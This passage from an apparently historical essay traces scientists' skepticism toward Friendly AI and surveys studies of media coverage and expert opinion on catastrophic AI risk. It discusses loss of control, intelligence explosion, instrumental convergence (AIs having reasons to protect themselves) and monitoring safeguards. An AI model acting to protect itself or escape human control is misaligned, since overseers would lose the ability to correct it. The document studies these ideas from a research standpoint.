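The same attitude appears in a more considered form in the work of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society. In 2008 its president convened a panel of leading researchers to study the field's long-term future. AAAI's *Report from the Panel Chairs* cites media discussion and anxieties among the public and scientists as reasons for the study, and says the committee was to address "the myths and potential realities" behind those anxieties. The panel conferred for months by e-mail and telephone, then met at Asilomar in California at the end of February 2009.

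That August, the panel's two chairs, Horvitz and Selman (2009), published an interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*. One of the panel's three subgroups had reviewed popular expectations. The chairs took their example of utopian thinking from Kurzweil and traced the fear of catastrophe to novels and films about people losing control of robots. They cited Kurzweil's book and a forthcoming film of the same name as examples of a sense of urgency among non-experts. The report mentions neither Yudkowsky nor Friendly AI.

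This looks like strong support for the first explanation, but the subgroup also reviewed earlier writings on an intelligence explosion and existing efforts to develop principles for the behaviour of autonomous systems. The chairs did not list those writings, so we cannot tell whether the panel had read Yudkowsky's. The chairs reported overall skepticism about an intelligence explosion, a "coming singularity", and a large-scale loss of control over intelligent systems. The doubts about an explosion and a loss of control bear directly on the case for Friendly AI, whoever had described those dangers to the panel.

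The subgroup wanted scientists to tell the public how unlikely the radical outcomes were, and to share the reasons for their "overall comfort". Horvitz and Selman did not give those reasons in the interim report. They came closest when they compared AI scientists with the biologists who had met at Asilomar in 1975 to discuss recombinant DNA. The biologists had just learned to modify genes and had halted their own research, whereas AI scientists openly described the pace of their field as "somewhat disappointing". Slow progress is a sensible reason to feel no urgency, but it is little guide to whether a later breakthrough would be safe.

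Although the panel doubted that there was an emergency, it recommended expanding some of the work that Yudkowsky wanted. Its members agreed that research into verifying how complex computer systems can behave was valuable, and some asked for a better definition of an intelligence explosion and the forms it might take.

Selman later described the panel's mood in a talk. According to Selman, in *Intelligence Explosion*, the warnings had come from outside AI, and the panel felt that they were too alarmist and perhaps "over-hyped". Scientists tend to discount alarms from people outside their field. An institute whose founder had not been to college, and which ran conferences with Kurzweil, was especially likely to meet that reaction.

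### Skeptics who knew the people or the books

Nick Szabo, a computer scientist known for his work on digital contracts, knew about the Singularity movement through friends who had joined it, not just through newspapers. He mentioned them at the start of a 2011 blog post criticising the Singularity. Some of his objections were to claims that are not part of the case for Friendly AI. For example, he pointed out that physical limits eventually flatten every exponential curve. But a machine could become far more capable than people long before it reached those limits.

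Szabo's argument about specialisation is more relevant. Computers had taken over arithmetic, accounting and typesetting one at a time, and he expected specialised machines to beat any general intelligence in the marketplace. He also drew on his experience with evolutionary programming, in which software improves through trial and selection. Such programs learn only as well as they can simulate their surroundings, and they cannot simulate their own future versions without running them, so he did not expect runaway self-improvement. If he was right, Yudkowsky's first condition for making his institute unnecessary would be met. Evidence could settle this technical disagreement, unlike the complaint about escapism. Szabo's case still leaves out the argument about goals, which he may have thought pointless to discuss if no such machine was coming.

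Ben Goertzel is the clearest example of someone who read the originals and disagreed, although he was no skeptic about AI. He had endorsed Yudkowsky's 2001 book and was trying to build a general AI. Goertzel (2015) compared a collection of Yudkowsky's blog posts with *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom's book on the dangers of AI, and concluded that Yudkowsky had already expressed all of its big ideas. He accepted much of what the two works shared. He even thought the gap between human-level AI and a transformed world would be much shorter than the sixteen years Kurzweil allowed.

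Goertzel's main objection was that both writers treated disaster as the expected result in informal discussion, when their formal arguments showed only that a superintelligence *could* be disastrous. He also thought that they had found a fault in one kind of design, a machine that maximises a reward, and attributed it to AI in general. He preferred a theory of "open-ended intelligence", in which a mind develops by organising itself in close contact with its surroundings and has no fixed quantity to maximise.

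The complaint about likelihood is fair, and it applies to Barrat as well. The other objection helps only if developers avoid building reward-maximisers, and a mind that outgrows its original goals might outgrow its concern for people too. Hibbard had also criticised Yudkowsky's texts in detail as early as 2003. So the original texts had informed critics, but both were already interested in making superhuman AI safe.

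In *Future of AI 5*, the machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence (2016) criticised both the popular literature and Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and called belief in a coming singularity a religion, "Singularism". He wrote that Bostrom's book was about reaching heaven, in the form of immortality through uploading, and escaping hell, "death by killer terminator robot". Lawrence named the book but described a danger from films rather than the one Bostrom argued for. Goertzel, who had studied the same book, found in it the problem of the paperclip machine.

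Lawrence's strongest point, which did not depend on that description, was that the debate about machines of the distant future was drawing attention away from privacy, which he considered people's main protection against algorithms already in use. DeepMind, which Google had bought amid warnings of doom, had obtained the data of 1.6 million patients from a London hospital trust without anybody consulting them. A supporter of Friendly AI can accept his point, though the two causes compete for researchers' time and newspaper space.

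### The claims compared

The table sets out what each skeptic was answering and whether the claim they rejected belongs to Friendly AI.

| Skeptic | Date | What they were answering | Claim they rejected | Does Friendly AI make it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed researcher | 2001 | Yudkowsky's draft, through a reporter | Theory is worth having before there is code | Yes |
| Halevy | 2001 | The question of friendliness, through a reporter | Friendliness is a hard problem that needs attention now | Yes |
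| Aaronson | 2008 | Kurzweil's 2005 book | Human-level AI and uploading will arrive by about 2045 | No |
| Horgan | 2008, 2016 | Kurzweil, then Yudkowsky | A Singularity is a realistic prospect | Partly: superhuman AI, but no date and no immortality |
| AAAI panel | 2008–09 | Kurzweil, fiction, and earlier writings on an intelligence explosion | A singularity is coming, with an explosion and loss of control | Partly: the explosion and loss of control, as dangers |
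| Szabo | 2011 | A movement his friends had joined | General AI will beat specialised machines and run away | Mostly |
| O'Neil | 2013 | A Kurzweil interview, a 2010 article, Muehlhauser and Vinge | Believers in a Singularity can safely hold great power | No |
| Goertzel | 2015 | Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's books | Disaster is likely from any superintelligence without special safeguards | Yes |
| Lawrence | 2016 | Popular literature and Bostrom's book | The singularity deserves so much of the debate | Partly: it asks for early work, not for neglect of present harms |

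Aaronson, Horgan, the AAAI panel and O'Neil all name Kurzweil among their targets. O'Neil fits the first explanation best, followed by Horgan in 2008. Goertzel fits the second, and Szabo comes fairly close. Halevy and the unnamed researcher fit the third, as do most of Aaronson's reasons and the only reason in the AAAI report.

A reporter asked Halevy about friendliness four years before Kurzweil's book came out, while Aaronson wrote after reading that book and two years of Overcoming Bias. Both answered that AI was much too hard for the question to be pressing. If popular accounts had caused their skepticism, their objections should have differed. It seems more likely that popular coverage gave many skeptics something to reject, and that they rejected it because of their experience of AI.

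Coverage may still have helped that verdict survive. Yudkowsky answers everyone who finds the subject premature by arguing that a date does not matter, because preparation could take longer than the warning, but hardly any journalist reported this argument. Halevy himself was responding to whatever McCullagh had told him by telephone or e-mail. These nine cases are also a poor sample, because they include only people who spoke publicly and omit any scientist who found the idea too silly to mention.

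### What researchers have measured

Three studies provide numbers on coverage, readers and experts. Horvitz, who had co-chaired the AAAI panel, and Fast studied coverage in the New York Times, using everything it published between January 1986 and mid-2016, more than three million articles. They extracted over 8,000 paragraphs that mentioned artificial intelligence or robots, and paid three people to read each one and mark its tone and which hopes and fears from a list it expressed, if any.

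Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one throughout the thirty years. Discussion of AI fell to its lowest level in 1995 and rose sharply from late 2009. The share of AI articles mentioning a fear of losing control of AI also more than tripled from its 1980s level, but that level was very low. The readers found only 231 mentions of this fear in thirty years.

Even that figure is probably too high, because Fast and Horvitz counted a hope or fear if just one of the three readers marked it. When they checked this rule on military uses of AI, about a fifth of the paragraphs it picked out did not belong. Their category for loss of control also covers anything from a film about Skynet to a scientists' meeting, and they had no separate category for a machine that pursues a badly chosen goal. A scientist who read the Times every day between 2001 and 2008 would have seen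 few warnings of any kind about AI. Alarming newspaper stories are therefore less likely to have put scientists off Friendly AI in those years, although Kurzweil's book or a single memorable profile could have done so.

Experiments can test whether such stories put readers off at all. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three, run in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. One group read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity. Other groups read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in content but not in tone.

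The threatening headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. This suggests the headlines made people slightly less skeptical. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about present harms, which people rated as more likely than catastrophe whatever they had read. In the second experiment, readers of the threatening headlines did rate the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. But after a correction for the number of tests, this difference just missed the usual standard of significance (*p* = 0.051), and the effect did not appear in the larger third experiment.

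This is evidence against Horgan and Lawrence if they meant that frightening stories make ordinary readers forget other problems. Both could reply that they had institutions in mind. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a review published in September 2026, makes the same distinction. It counts the experiments against the simple account in which such stories distract individuals, but leaves open how they affect funding, expertise and the attention of regulators.

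Experts often worry about the effect of stories on other people. Participants interviewed in 2022 for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* complained that popular culture had polarised opinion about AI, and most thought that its dominant stories came from science fiction rather than the technology. One mentioned the "wonderful stories" in the books by Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark, and warned that a danger is not the greatest one just because it is easy to describe. The AAAI panel had also worried about the public. Neither group was describing where its own members had learned about the subject.

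The survey in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) comes closest to addressing that question. Field e-mailed 1,090 people, most of whom had papers at a leading machine-learning conference, and received 111 responses. He asked how well they knew certain ideas from AI safety and ordinary machine learning.

| Idea | Experts who had never heard of it, or had only heard of it |
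|---|---|
| The AI alignment problem | 33% |
| Scalable oversight (supervising AIs more capable than people) | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence (different goals give AIs the same reasons to protect themselves) | 63% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | 77% |
| Markov random fields (a specialised statistical model) | 41% |

About three-quarters of these experts knew next to nothing about coherent extrapolated volition more than twenty years after Yudkowsky proposed it. Field's summary overstates their ignorance of instrumental convergence. He wrote that only 21 per cent had heard of it, but that is the share who claimed to know it well or fairly well. His table implies that 37 per cent knew at least a little about it.

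People who knew these ideas were less dismissive of the danger. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, 15 per cent agreed that people could always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41 per cent of the rest. Field concluded that some skepticism may come from unfamiliarity rather than disagreement, and suggested that cartoonish public versions of the danger, such as the *Terminator* films, might be one reason for it. That would support the first explanation.

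His data do not support so strong a conclusion. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking catastrophic risks overstated was −0.23, which accounts for only about 5 per cent of the variation in opinion. Roughly a tenth of the sample worked on AI safety, and most of those came from the fellowship that funded the survey. These respondents naturally knew the terms and worried about the danger. Skeptics may also have declined to study a subject they had already judged unpromising.

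Field also tested whether reading changes minds. Each person read one of four short texts, including a passage on AI by Stuart Russell, Bill Joy's old warning about new technologies, and a Wired article that served as a comparison. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but not by enough to rule out chance. Only 87 people reached this stage, about 22 for each text, so he could have missed a moderate effect. One of them complained that a text's extrapolations smelled of the thinking "that Kurzweil used in his books", which suggests that an association with Kurzweil could still discredit somebody else's warning two decades after *The Singularity Is Near*.

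Many of the others gave the same answer as Halevy. Forty-two per cent agreed that general AI was too far away to be worth worrying about, although 77 per cent thought that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

None of these studies can show what shaped scientists' opinions between 2001 and 2013. Fast and Horvitz covered those years but studied only articles, with no data on who read them or what readers concluded. Hoes and Gilardi tested members of the public in 2024, most of whom had probably heard of ChatGPT. Field questioned experts after prominent colleagues had made the danger a respectable subject, and did not ask where they had first heard of it. The missing evidence is a survey from the period asking AI researchers what they thought Friendly AI was and who had told them about it.

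### How opinion changed inside the field

About five years after the Asilomar meeting, Selman reported a change of sentiment among "a good fraction" of AI researchers. He attributed this to machines starting to see and hear after more than fifty years, which let researchers connect those abilities to their existing methods for planning and reasoning. Few had predicted this, and many had given up on the neural networks that made it possible.

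The third explanation predicts this change. The argument about goals was the same in 2014 as in 2009, and press coverage was no calmer, but AI had begun to work. Bostrom's book came out at about the same time and presented the old argument with an Oxford philosopher's reputation and manner, so better presentation may also have contributed.

Selman's proposals are more surprising, since he had co-chaired a panel that doubted the whole danger. He suggested building safeguards into AI systems, such as provable limits on their behaviour or separate programs to monitor them, under the heading "Friendly AI by design". "Friendly AI" was Yudkowsky's term, but it had reached Selman through a colleague, the textbook author Russell, whom he credited with the phrase.

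In May 2023, many of the field's most prominent scientists signed a statement calling reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. On 28 September 2026, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, published a paper on an intelligence explosion with Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic and others. Some of the AAAI panelists had asked for research on the subject seventeen years earlier, when the warnings still came from outside the field. Skeptics can still question the motives of Pachocki and Clark, whose companies are trying to build such systems, but they can no longer object that nobody who builds working AI systems takes the idea seriously.
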